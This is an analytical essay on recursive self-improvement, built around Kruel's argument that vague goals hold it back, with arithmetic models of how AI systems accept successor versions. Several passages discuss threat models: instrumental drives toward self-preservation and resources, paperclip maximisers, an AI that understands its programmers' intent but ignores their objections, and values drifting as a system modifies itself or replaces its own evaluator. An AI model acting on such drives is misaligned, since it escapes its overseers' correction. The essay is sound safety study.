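# How the precision of an AI's goal limits its self-improvement

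## What a goal does in an AI that improves itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mostly philosophers and futurists discussed it. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own development work their models do, so claims that some system could soon improve itself quickly have become common. Judging such a claim requires asking what "better" means. Chen, Wang and Qu point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, that self-improvement only makes sense relative to an evaluator, which is whatever scores a new version of the system, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or a person. What the evaluator should score depends on the system's goal.

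### From Good's argument to seed AI

The original argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

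The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into steps. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, then that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same holds for the next machine, and the one after. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, acknowledges that this argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that assumption for the sake of argument and disputes the growth rates instead (at 2% a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years).

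A philosopher can assume that an AI improves itself, but an engineer building one has to include a procedure that takes two versions of the AI and returns the better one.

An AI built to run this process from a modest start is called a "seed AI", a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky expected that a young seed AI would have to begin with small parts of itself rather than a wholesale redesign. Programmers would supply "simple and clear-cut performance metrics" for this work, so even in this founding account the AI's first goals are precise ones set by people.

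No one has built a fully self-improving AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet".

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) revives an old puzzle about the "self" in "self-improvement". If little or none of the original code remains after enough rounds, in what sense did the system improve *itself*? *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On that reading, the shared goal connects each version to the next.

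### The loop

Stripped down, the process has four steps.

1. The system, alone or with people, proposes a successor: a new version with changed code, weights, tools or training method.
2. An evaluator scores the successor.
3. An acceptance rule turns the scores into a decision to adopt the successor or reject it.
4. The process starts again from whichever version is now in place.

Suppose a program computes digits of pi and can edit its own code. It starts at 1,000,000 correct digits per second on a particular machine, then proposes a successor with a different multiplication routine. An evaluator runs the successor for ten minutes, checks its output against digits from a separate trusted program, and calculates its correct digits per second. The program adopts any successor that makes no errors and runs at least 5% faster than the current version.

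After ten accepted gains of exactly 5%, the program runs at 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its starting speed, or about 1,629,000 digits per second. The total gain is 63% rather than 50% because the gains multiply. The first adds 50,000 digits per second and the tenth adds about 77,600. As Thorstad notes, steady percentage growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative ones. Rejected proposals take time but leave the program unchanged.

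An AI with a clear goal can still stop improving. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and is turned on its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more passes, for a total of about 24%. The goal is perfectly clear throughout, but the process stalls because this way of improving the code has run out of improvements to find.

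The score also covers only the part of the program that computes digits, while a different part writes the successors. A program that is 63% faster at computing pi may therefore be no better at editing code. Yampolskiy reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between weak self-improvement, where a roughly constant outside process makes the improvements, and strong self-improvement, where gains feed back into the process that produces them. For the pi program to qualify as strong, some of its gains must improve step 1.

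Claims about self-improvement usually concern its speed or its scope, or mix the two. Speed is how much the system improves per unit of time. It depends on the size of each gain and on the generation time, which is how long one round takes, from proposing a successor to adopting it. If every round succeeds, ten gains of 5% take ten days at one round a day and ten months at one round a month. Scope is the range of abilities that improve, and how far they rise before the process stalls. The pi program has almost no scope, because only one ability improves, and only on one machine.

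Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. The two are logically independent, but their combined effect would be dramatic. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than its parent and runs twice as fast. If the first takes two years to produce, the second takes one, the third six months, and the total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) stays below four years however many generations there are. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop this well short of infinity. The calculation also assumes that in every round, however short, something can tell that the successor is 10% more intelligent.

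### Precise, checkable, right

People tend to confuse three merits that a goal can have. A goal is *precise* when it gives a definite ranking of any two outcomes. It is *checkable* when an available procedure can establish, with acceptable effort, whether the system has attained it. It is the *right* goal when its ranking of outcomes matches what the people who set it actually want.

Yampolskiy summarises a proposal by Mahoney that defines a goal precisely, as a mathematical function *G* from natural numbers to real numbers. A program's output is encoded as a natural number, and *G* maps that number to a real number, the score. Any two outputs can therefore be compared by their scores. A program is recursively self-improving with respect to *G* if it outputs a successor that scores higher on *G*, which outputs another that scores higher still, and so on without end. The definition of a goal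 does not require that anyone can compute *G*.

A goal can be precise and still be impossible to check. One example is the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips that exist on 1 January 2500. Once everyone agrees on what a paperclip is, any two futures can be compared by their paperclip counts. But an evaluator that has to choose between two successors this week cannot count the paperclips that will exist in 2500.

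A goal can be easy to test and still not rank two possible successors. For "Get better at chess and poker", the test is to play a successor against the current version at both games and see whether it wins. But suppose one successor is much better at chess and slightly worse at poker, while another is much better at poker and slightly worse at chess. Even with exact match results, the goal doesn't rank these two until somebody decides how much a chess win is worth relative to a poker win. Yampolskiy uses this pair of games to show how hard it can be to say that something is an improvement at all.

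A goal can be precise and checkable but still wrong. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anyone with access to the codebase can verify this count. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company does not reward staff for the number. A self-improving system whose goal was to increase the number could do so by writing everything at twice the length. Lines of code are a proxy here, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal.

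Three goals illustrate how these properties combine in practice.

*Computing digits of pi* is a precise goal when it is stated as correct digits per second on a given machine. It is also easy to check, because a second program can verify the digits using a different formula. Whether it is the right goal depends on what someone wants from it. It is fine for someone who wants digits of pi or a stress test for a new computer, but nearly useless for someone who hoped to end up with a generally capable AI.

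*Making paperclips* sounds just as precise, but it isn't quite. It leaves open whether a clip counts if it is one millimetre long or too weak to hold paper, and whether the aim is the number in existence at one moment or the number ever made, and by what date. Once those questions are settled, the goal is precise. Someone can check it inside a factory by counting the boxes, but checking gets harder as the clips spread out in space and time. It is still not the right goal, because a factory owner wants clips that sell at a profit and would be horrified to see the world's steel supply made into them. That mismatch is why paperclips became a stock example in writing about the dangers of AI.

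*Becoming a better mathematician* is the hard case, and probably the nearest of the three to what people want from a self-improving AI. Suppose one successor proves more theorems from a list of open problems, and another proves fewer but poses questions that mathematicians spend years on. The goal doesn't specify which is the better mathematician. Progress towards it is also only partly checkable, because software can verify a formal proof almost beyond doubt, but no comparable procedure exists for judging whether a question was worth asking. Evaluators vary widely in reliability, and Chen and colleagues rank them in a "verification hierarchy", from formal proof down to the model's own confidence. The critic Alexander Kruel has argued that this kind of vagueness holds self-improvement back.

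A system pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps with something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives extra resources and continued operation as examples of instrumental goals. Self-improvement is usually instrumental too. For example, a faster multiplication routine is useful in the pi program only because it yields more digits.

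### Fixed and open-ended improvement

In all of these cases the goal stays the same while the system changes. Anthropic runs a real loop like this each time it releases a model. Claude, the company's AI, is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is improving training code and not itself, so this is only a fragment of recursive self-improvement, but it is good evidence of how much a capable system can achieve when people fix the goal in advance and can measure progress with a clock.

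Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all the work they surveyed falls under it. They contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it, and has no fixed outside standard. Bounded improvement converges and outsiders can measure its progress, while open-ended improvement need not converge.

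An AI that improves itself can also keep its evaluator fixed for a period and then replace it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators alongside the agents they score. Within each period, called an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while challengers train in parallel. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher on held-out examples with known answers, such as code changes that developers had already accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. On a coding benchmark, the best agent from this process passed 82.1% of tasks that were not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for a version whose evaluators never changed.

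That is a real gain from letting the judge change, but judges were still tested partly against known answers from outside the loop. In the coding runs, challengers also earned credit for rejecting work that the displaced evaluator had accepted, so the standard for judges shifted a little from epoch to epoch.

Without outside answers, it is hard to say what would count as an improvement in the criteria. If the old criteria are used to judge the new ones, they still control what gets adopted, and the loop is less open-ended than it looks. If the new criteria are used instead, almost any set can pass by its own standards, including a bad one. Yampolskiy attributes a version of this difficulty to de Garis, in which the structures at the very top of a self-improving system have no higher-level module to judge a change to them.

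## The argument that vague goals hold self-improvement back

Alexander Kruel argued against fast self-improvement on the grounds that it is hard to say what counts as "better". Kruel, who described himself as a layman, wrote under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. From about 2010 to 2013 he directed the argument mostly at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity that warned of an AI improving itself too fast for anyone to stop. His post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* drew more than 500 comments. He developed much of his case in comment threads like that one, so readers have to piece the full argument together.

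In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (March 2012), Kruel asked whether the charity deserved donations. He listed five premises that must all be true for an AI to "go FOOM", the site's slang for explosive self-improvement. Fast self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building a general AI, and people must develop general AI quickly. The five together can be improbable even when each looks likely. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33%.

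Vagueness matters mainly to the premise about the default result. Kruel had three reasons for thinking so, which he tended not to separate. The first is that an AI will not improve itself unless its makers define self-improvement as a goal. The second is that a vague goal takes a lot of knowledge to interpret, and the third is that it gives the AI little to measure its improvement against.

### Whether self-improvement needs its own instructions

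The argument about motivation goes roughly like this.

1. General intelligence is an ability, and having it does not commit a system to any particular use of it.
2. A system can pursue most goals in many ways, and nothing in the goal favours the fast or efficient ones.
3. Rapid self-improvement is one of those ways, and a complicated one. Someone has to define what the "self" is, which changes are legitimate, and how much time and energy to spend.
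4. Complicated behaviour that works well almost never appears as an unforeseen side effect.
5. So a general AI will not rapidly improve itself unless its makers specify that it should.

On this view, an AI with the goal of reaching Africa might just wait for continental drift. Kruel also thought the SIAI applied a double standard, because it insisted that an AI would not be friendly to people unless programmers made it so, yet expected an AI to improve itself without being programmed to.

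One commenter answered with the example of an ordinary chess program, whose programmers specify checkmate and leave the program to find the moves. Kruel replied, correctly, that the program still needs some metric for choosing among moves, but the goal provides one. The program ranks moves by whether they lead to mate, and if two lines both mate in three, it takes whichever it found first. The goal can also include speed, because people usually want results soon and build that preference in. Even without that preference, a system that runs a small risk of destruction every year has a slight reason to leave for Africa now rather than later.

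But Kruel's follow-up was better than the reply. He asked at what level of general intelligence a chess program would start improving its chess without limit. A program that only picks from a list of legal moves never would, however strong it got, because rewriting its own code isn't one of those moves.

Steve Omohundro had already described what such a program lacks. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) points out that a more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves a system's performance for its whole future. A system that can change its own software or hardware, and that chooses actions by predicting how well each would serve its goal, will therefore tend to choose such improvements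 as a means to that goal, even if nobody listed self-improvement among its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a general version of this idea, that a few intermediate goals serve almost all possible final goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

An example shows when the reasoning works. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and a redesign would halt production for 50 days and then raise output by 10%. Over *T* days, the machine makes 1,000*T* clips without the redesign and 1,100(*T* − 50) with it, so the redesign produces more clips once *T* exceeds 550 days. If the goal covers only one year, the machine makes 346,500 clips with the redesign and 365,000 without it. In general, an improvement that halts production for *c* days and then raises output by a fraction *g* increases the total when *T* > *c*(1 + *g*)/*g*.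 If the goal has no end date, almost any lasting improvement is worth the lost production.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which he had posted by November 2011, Kruel suggested that each gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last, so an AI might do better to use the intelligence it has. In the same formula, *c* then grows and *g* shrinks until no realistic *T* is long enough. That could well happen, but it could also happen with a perfectly precise goal.

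Short tasks are a more serious exception. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) points out that however intelligent a system is, if its task is bounded, such as translating one document, it need not have open-ended goals that call for self-preservation, more resources or a better mind. Pursuing those things would make it worse at translating. Kruel expected builders to include limits on time, space and energy in most goals as a matter of course, though whether they would get the limits right is a separate dispute.

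By 2013 Kruel was also objecting that Omohundro's drives are themselves vague. He thought "protect yourself" and "improve yourself" were less like winning at chess than like being better at mathematics than Terence Tao, and that programmers would find them just as hard to encode. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who argued with Kruel at length that year, replied that complex behaviour sometimes follows from a simpler assumption. The paperclip calculation, for example, includes only paperclips and days, with no term for self-improvement, but the machine redesigns itself because the calculation gives a higher number of clips if it does. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same point about learning, arguing that a mind may sometimes have to behave as curious people do but can do so without valuing curiosity for its own sake.

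Training might also produce drives that nobody intended. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to evolution, which favoured genetic fitness and gave people a separate desire for hot meals. Drexler is wary of such comparisons. His later essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (November 2025) argues that AI development exerts different selection pressures from biological evolution, and so gives different reasons to expect particular default behaviours. Evidence from human behaviour is also inconclusive. Omohundro mentions that people spend $8 billion a year on self-improvement, while Kruel asked why, then, it is so hard to get people to learn anything.

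Another commenter thought the default hardly mattered, because one self-improving AI would be enough. If each of 100 independent projects had a 1% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a fair reply to the claim that most AIs wouldn't try to improve themselves, but it doesn't address a general obstacle, which would stop all 100 projects for the same reason.

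The claim that self-improvement needs its own explicit definition holds for chess programs and translators, but it fails for any system that can change itself, can predict the results, and has a goal that runs long enough. The question now matters somewhat less in practice, because people set up self-improvement loops on purpose, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude to speed up training code. But the paperclip machine could do its calculation only because it had a value for *g*, and it is not obvious what value an AI would use if its goal were to become a better mathematician.

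### What it takes to understand a vague goal

Kruel's argument about knowledge is shorter.

1. An AI cannot work towards a goal until it knows what the goal means.
2. The vaguer the goal, the more knowledge it takes to work that out.
3. An AI that has not yet improved itself knows little.
4. So a vague goal demands at the start what the AI could only acquire by improving.

His example was an AI whose goal was to become faster than any human Formula 1 driver. He asked how it could be clever enough to learn racing by itself and yet fail to notice that racing has rules. He suspected that the difficulties partly offset each other, because an AI that knew enough to pursue a vague goal would also know enough to pursue it sensibly.

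A commenter replied that a general AI told to make paperclips, without knowing what a paperclip is, would find out, and that a system that gave up would be a narrow AI. Kruel objected that this defined general AI as having superhuman sophistication, which left nothing to argue about. The commenter answered that human-level ability would be enough. This seems right, since a person who had never seen a paperclip could look it up in a minute.

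The third premise fits current AI development poorly. Kruel, like Yudkowsky before him, pictured a young AI that starts with very little, but developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text before asking them to improve anything. Drexler had already noted that developers trained translation systems on open-ended collections of text, and that broad knowledge of the world could make a system better at even a narrow job. An AI can therefore learn what people mean by their words before it begins to improve itself.

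However, looking things up makes a goal less vague only when there is an answer to find. An AI can learn what people call a paperclip because people mostly agree. But it could read everything ever written about mathematicians and still not know which of two successors is the better mathematician, because mathematicians themselves disagree.

Some critics go further than Kruel and deny that a very capable AI could misread its goal at all. The dispute started with a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, in which programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and make its output the AI's goal. The AI behaves well during development, but later it becomes powerful enough to fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, which the network also classifies as smiles. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that an AI able to take over the galaxy could hardly be too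 stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and generalized the objection. The nanny is an AI that sets out to make people happy and decides to put them all on dopamine drips. Loosemore argues that such an AI would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. So when its programmers object that the drip plan is a mistake, it has every reason to suspect its own reasoning. If it answers "I don't care", it must regard its conclusions as infallible. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he doubts that any coherent intelligence could hold it while knowing its own weaknesses.

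Bensinger answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He argued that an AI can know exactly what its programmers meant and still not act on it, because that knowledge is part of its model of the world, while its choices depend on what its code makes it value. The programmers also have to write that code before any superintelligence exists to help them. By the time the AI understands them better than they understand themselves, it is already pursuing the goal they wrote.

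Bensinger's reply seems right about the smiling faces. The AI in that story makes no mistake, because its goal is a high output from the network, and tiny smileys produce one. If the programmers object, the AI learns something about them but has no reason to stop. Loosemore's argument works for a different design, in which the AI's goal is to do what the programmers meant and it keeps revising its belief about what that was, so it treats an objection as evidence. Loosemore favours designs in which many weak constraints together determine behaviour. He remarks that about seven billion such minds already exist, in the form of people, and none of the strictly logical kind. A "dumb superintelligence" therefore looks possible but not inevitable.

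The argument about knowledge is also weaker if programmers replace a vague goal like "make people happy" with a crude classifier. The AI then doesn't have to understand happiness to improve, and it may quickly get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Loosemore had also argued that an AI so confused about its goal would never have become powerful in the first place, which comes close to Kruel's view. Bensinger replied that it is easy to set up a feedback loop with the real world that rewards a machine for being smarter, but hard to set up one that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas. A wrong belief about how steel bends shows up the next time the machine bends some, whereas a wrong idea of happiness can go unnoticed for years. This is a good reply to Loosemore, but it concedes something to Kruel, because it attributes the ease of making a machine smarter to feedback from the real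 world.

### What the AI measures itself against

The last and most important argument concerns that score.

1. To improve itself, an AI must be able to tell better successors from worse ones.
2. It does this by comparing their output with the specification in its goal.
3. The vaguer the specification, the fewer differences between successors it can score.
4. So the vaguer the goal, the less efficiently the AI can improve itself.

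Kruel argued that making paperclips is a much more complex goal than computing digits of pi, and that complex goals need complex "optimization parameters", by which he meant the detailed design specifications that an AI uses to judge its own progress. His argument is stronger if the specifications have to be precise rather than detailed. "Compute as many digits of pi as possible in an hour" is a very short specification, but it is enough to rank any two programs on the same machine. A hundred pages on what makes a good mathematician might not be enough to rank two candidates.

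He gave examples of goals that provide no ranking at all. One was asking an AI to create "qucks" when nobody knows what a quck is. Another was asking it for the shortest route from Gotham City to Atlantis. A better route-finding algorithm wouldn't help, because nothing would count as a shorter route. In 2013 he applied this to mathematics, writing that chess has a definition of winning, whereas mathematics has clear rules but no definition of what it means to win. This claim is too strong for formal proofs, but it holds for choosing which questions to work on.

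Kruel rejected Omohundro's drives, but the two agree here more than either side of the forum dispute tended to notice. In Omohundro's account, a system about to modify itself will first try to clarify its goals, because programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, and future versions are unlikely to preserve goals that are not explicit. When goals conflict, as with chess and poker, the system also has to weigh them, and Omohundro expects it to end up with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

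His argument for this uses circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. The same can happen to an AI choosing successors. If its evaluator ranks version B above A, C above B, and A above C, the AI can adopt a higher-ranked version every round and be back where it started after three.

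*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* questions whether an AI would clarify its goals at all, and compares Omohundro's claim with a remark by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky describes an AI that first improves itself haphazardly, making changes that are improvements on balance but may also shift its values. Later it becomes smart enough to guarantee its improvements, and its values then freeze. If that is possible, an AI with an unclear goal can still improve itself, but it risks changing the goal in the process, which is a different problem from the one Kruel raised.

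Bensinger denied that a working AI could have a vague goal. Goals, he wrote, are just the outcomes that a system tends to produce. Any system that produces outcomes has goals in this sense, however muddled its instructions were, and a "goal" that never affects what a system does is not really a goal. This argument has some merit, because running code always does something definite. When programmers turn a vague instruction into code, they or the training process settle every open question, whether or not anyone notices.

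But Bensinger's definition doesn't help an AI choose a successor, because the AI needs a criterion it can apply before the outcomes arrive. Another commenter in the thread imagined two robots that paint everything blue. Someone then installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One robot presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. Both had produced the same outcomes until the button appeared, yet they would choose different successors. The robot that cares how things look to people would welcome a version that finds the button sooner. Bensinger's definition also includes an AI that adopts successors by tossing a coin, since it produces outcomes too, but there is no reason to expect that AI to improve.

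A third participant imagined an AI whose goal is definite but encrypted, so the AI can't consult it until it has done an enormous amount of computation. While working on the decryption, the AI could get much better at it, since faster code and more computing power would help whatever the goal turns out to be. This suggests a weakness in Kruel's second premise, that an AI must judge its successors against the specification of its final output.

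### Improving against a general measure

Prediction error is the obvious candidate for a measure that doesn't depend on the final goal. Kruel listed a similar goal, "modeling states of affairs well", among those his opponents expected an AI to adopt by itself, and he regarded such goals as very vague. But this one can be defined exactly. If the AI assigned a probability *p* to what then happened, its error is −log₂ *p* bits. The error is 1 bit if the AI gave the event a 50% chance, and about 0.32 bits if it gave 80%. The version of the AI with the lower average error over many events predicts better. AI companies track a measure of this kind, pretraining loss, while they train their models.

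This calculation doesn't involve the final goal, yet better prediction helps with most goals. One of Kruel's critics described how this would work for an AI that makes paperclips. The AI finds that certain changes make it better at modelling the world, which lets it make more paperclips, so it makes more changes of that kind. The second premise is false as it stands, because an AI can improve, possibly by a lot, on a measure that doesn't depend on its final goal.

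A general measure still requires a choice of what to predict. The table gives made-up errors, in bits per event, for a current version and three successors, along with averages for two mixtures of test data.

| Version | Weather | Computer code | Half weather, half code | 90% weather, 10% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Successor A | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| Successor B | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 2.04 |
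| Successor C | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Successor C beats the current version on any mixture, so the AI can adopt it without knowing what it will be used for. Successors A and B tie on the even mixture, but on the weather-heavy one, A is the best of the four and B is worse than the current version. Choosing the mixture means deciding which abilities matter, and that decision has to come from a goal. A vague goal doesn't hold back improvements like C, and an AI that is still poor at most things may find many of them.

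An AI can also predict well without being competent at a particular task. Drexler notes that even a perfectly general learning algorithm, which could learn any skill, wouldn't be guaranteed to learn a particular one, because time, information and resources are limited. An AI might predict what mathematicians will write next and still be unable to finish a hard proof. Someone has to test a successor on hard proofs to find out whether it can finish them.

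Drexler describes self-improvement in terms of tasks like that. He argues that AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, each advance speeds up the others, and the technology as a whole improves recursively even if no single system rewrites itself. Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and sees no obvious limit to its pace. He agrees with Kruel that a self-transforming agent is not the natural result of AI research, but he doesn't think this makes fast progress any less likely.

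In Drexler's picture, the overall goal can stay vague because each job has a narrower one. A chip designer can aim for more calculations per watt, and an algorithm developer for the same accuracy with less computation. People can decide which jobs to do next, helped by AI services that predict what they would approve of. Each job still needs its own measure of success, and whoever picks the jobs has to deal with the vague overall goal.

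Kruel's own argument supports the same conclusion, though it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. He thought a single AI with simple, stable values would make a poor inventor, because discoveries tend to come from many people pursuing different and sometimes odd aims. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, studied fractals without knowing that film-makers would one day use them to generate landscapes. If Kruel is right, one precise goal can limit the scope of self-improvement even as it speeds up progress on a narrow problem. This would be less of a problem with a large collection of separately measured tasks, provided that someone occasionally funds the unusual ones.

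Only one of Kruel's three arguments, the one about measurement, holds up, and in a weaker form. An AI needs a way to rank its successors, but it can do much of this using prediction error and scores on separate research tasks instead of its final goal. A vague goal holds improvement back when those measures disagree or don't apply, such as when the AI must choose between a successor that proves more theorems and one that asks better questions.

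## Finding which successors a goal cannot tell apart

"Become a better mathematician" could mean proving as many theorems as possible from a fixed list, answering the questions that other mathematicians ask, or finding shorter proofs of known results. Each of these is a *sharpening* of the goal, a precise goal that someone could reasonably take the vague one to mean. If we treat a vague goal as a set of sharpenings, we can work out roughly how vagueness affects a self-improving system.

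The goal and the acceptance rule together determine the *acceptable successors*, which are all the new versions they allow. When a goal has only one sharpening, such as correct digits of pi per second on a given machine, a successor is either better than the current version or it isn't. When a goal has several, a successor may be better under some but not others, and the rule has to cover that case. A strict rule accepts a successor only if it is better under every sharpening, while a permissive rule accepts one that is better under at least one.

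### Strict and permissive rules

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 candidates in a round, and its goal has ten sharpenings. Each sharpening favours a given candidate over the current version with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The chance that all ten favour it is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the strict rule passes about one candidate. The permissive rule rejects a candidate only if all ten count against it, which is equally unlikely, so it passes about 999. With a single precise goal, either rule would pass about 500.

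The strict loop tends to stall. No candidate passes in about 38% of rounds, and with 20 sharpenings a candidate passes only about once in a thousand rounds. The permissive loop can adopt a new version every round, but the system drifts because the loop selects barely better than chance. If people had one particular sharpening in mind, an accepted candidate is better by that sharpening with probability 50.05%, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random.

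A probability of 1/2 is also too high, since most changes to a working system make it worse. If a candidate has only a one in ten chance of being better under each sharpening, the strict rule passes one candidate in ten billion. The permissive rule still passes 651 out of 1,000, but the average candidate it passes is better under only 1.5 of the ten sharpenings, so the system probably gets worse.

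Kruel's claim that vagueness holds back self-improvement is therefore right when the rule for adopting successors is strict. When the rule is permissive, vagueness speeds up adoption but removes most of the AI's reason to want the successors.

The same arithmetic applies when engineers design for several objectives at once, such as quality and cost. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that either of two solutions beats the other on all *m* independent objectives as 1/2^(*m*−1). The chance that a given candidate beats the current version is half that, 1/2^*m*, as in the strict rule above. The paper also counts Pareto-optimal solutions, which no other solution improves on in one respect without being worse in another. On artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions, fewer than 5% were Pareto optimal with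 two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. With 20 objectives, a system that started from a random solution would almost certainly have no improvement available that a strict rule could accept. When nearly all solutions are Pareto optimal, an algorithm that only picks from among them is close to picking at random, as *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) points out.

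A majority rule falls between the permissive and strict rules, but it can go in circles. If a candidate must be a gain under at least six of the ten sharpenings, about 377 pass, and each has a 66% chance of being better in the intended sense. Now suppose one sharpening ranks three versions A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, which is the same kind of circle as in Omohundro's example of the three cities. A permissive rule can go in circles with just two versions, but a strict rule can't, because every version it adopts is a gain under every sharpening.

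### When the sharpenings agree

Real sharpenings are rarely independent. A change that lets a system hold a longer argument in memory probably helps it prove theorems, answer questions and shorten proofs. We can model this by assuming that all ten sharpenings agree, for or against, on some fraction of candidates and vary independently on the rest, as before. That fraction then equals the correlation between any two sharpenings.

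| Correlation | Candidates passing the strict rule | Candidates passing the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 899 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 550 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the strict rule pass about a hundred times as many candidates. At a correlation of 1, the two rules pass the same candidates, so the vagueness doesn't affect the choice.

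Objectives can also conflict. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the solutions that no neighbouring solution beats on one objective without doing worse on another. A system that changes itself in small steps would stall at any of these if it accepted only changes that improve one objective without worsening another. With two objectives, the average number of such solutions fell from 82,093 when the correlation between the objectives was −0.9 to 672 when it was +0.9.

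A vague goal probably does more harm late in self-improvement than early. An immature system has bugs and slow code, and fixing them is an improvement under almost any sharpening of the goal. Once those are fixed, more of the remaining changes are trade-offs, such as spending less effort on proofs and more on choosing questions. Under a strict rule, vagueness may therefore barely slow self-improvement at first but still severely limit how far it can go.

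### Settling on one meaning

An AI may pick one sharpening without comparing it with others. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. On average, their programs varied more between attempts than with full descriptions. But on a large fraction of the tasks, a model settled on a single interpretation, often the wrong one, even across 25 attempts. Comparing its answers on those tasks did not reveal that the description was incomplete.

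Models don't reliably ask for clarification, either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing the words that identified what each question was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

An AI that silently picks one sharpening improves as fast as it would with a precise goal, since about 500 of its 1,000 candidates pass. But if it picked the wrong one and the ten sharpenings are independent, the successors it accepts are no more likely than chance to be better in the sense people intended. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 75%, which may be good enough for a while. Rapid gains are therefore not evidence that a system's goal was clear to begin with, because the system may have guessed what it meant.

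### Goals that are easy to satisfy

A precise goal can also leave many successors tied if it only requires reaching a threshold and nothing beyond that counts. Kruel's AI that waits for continental drift to carry it to Africa has a goal like this, because every plan that ends in Africa satisfies it equally well. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he suggested that a paperclip maker could likewise wait for paperclips to form by chance out of chaos.

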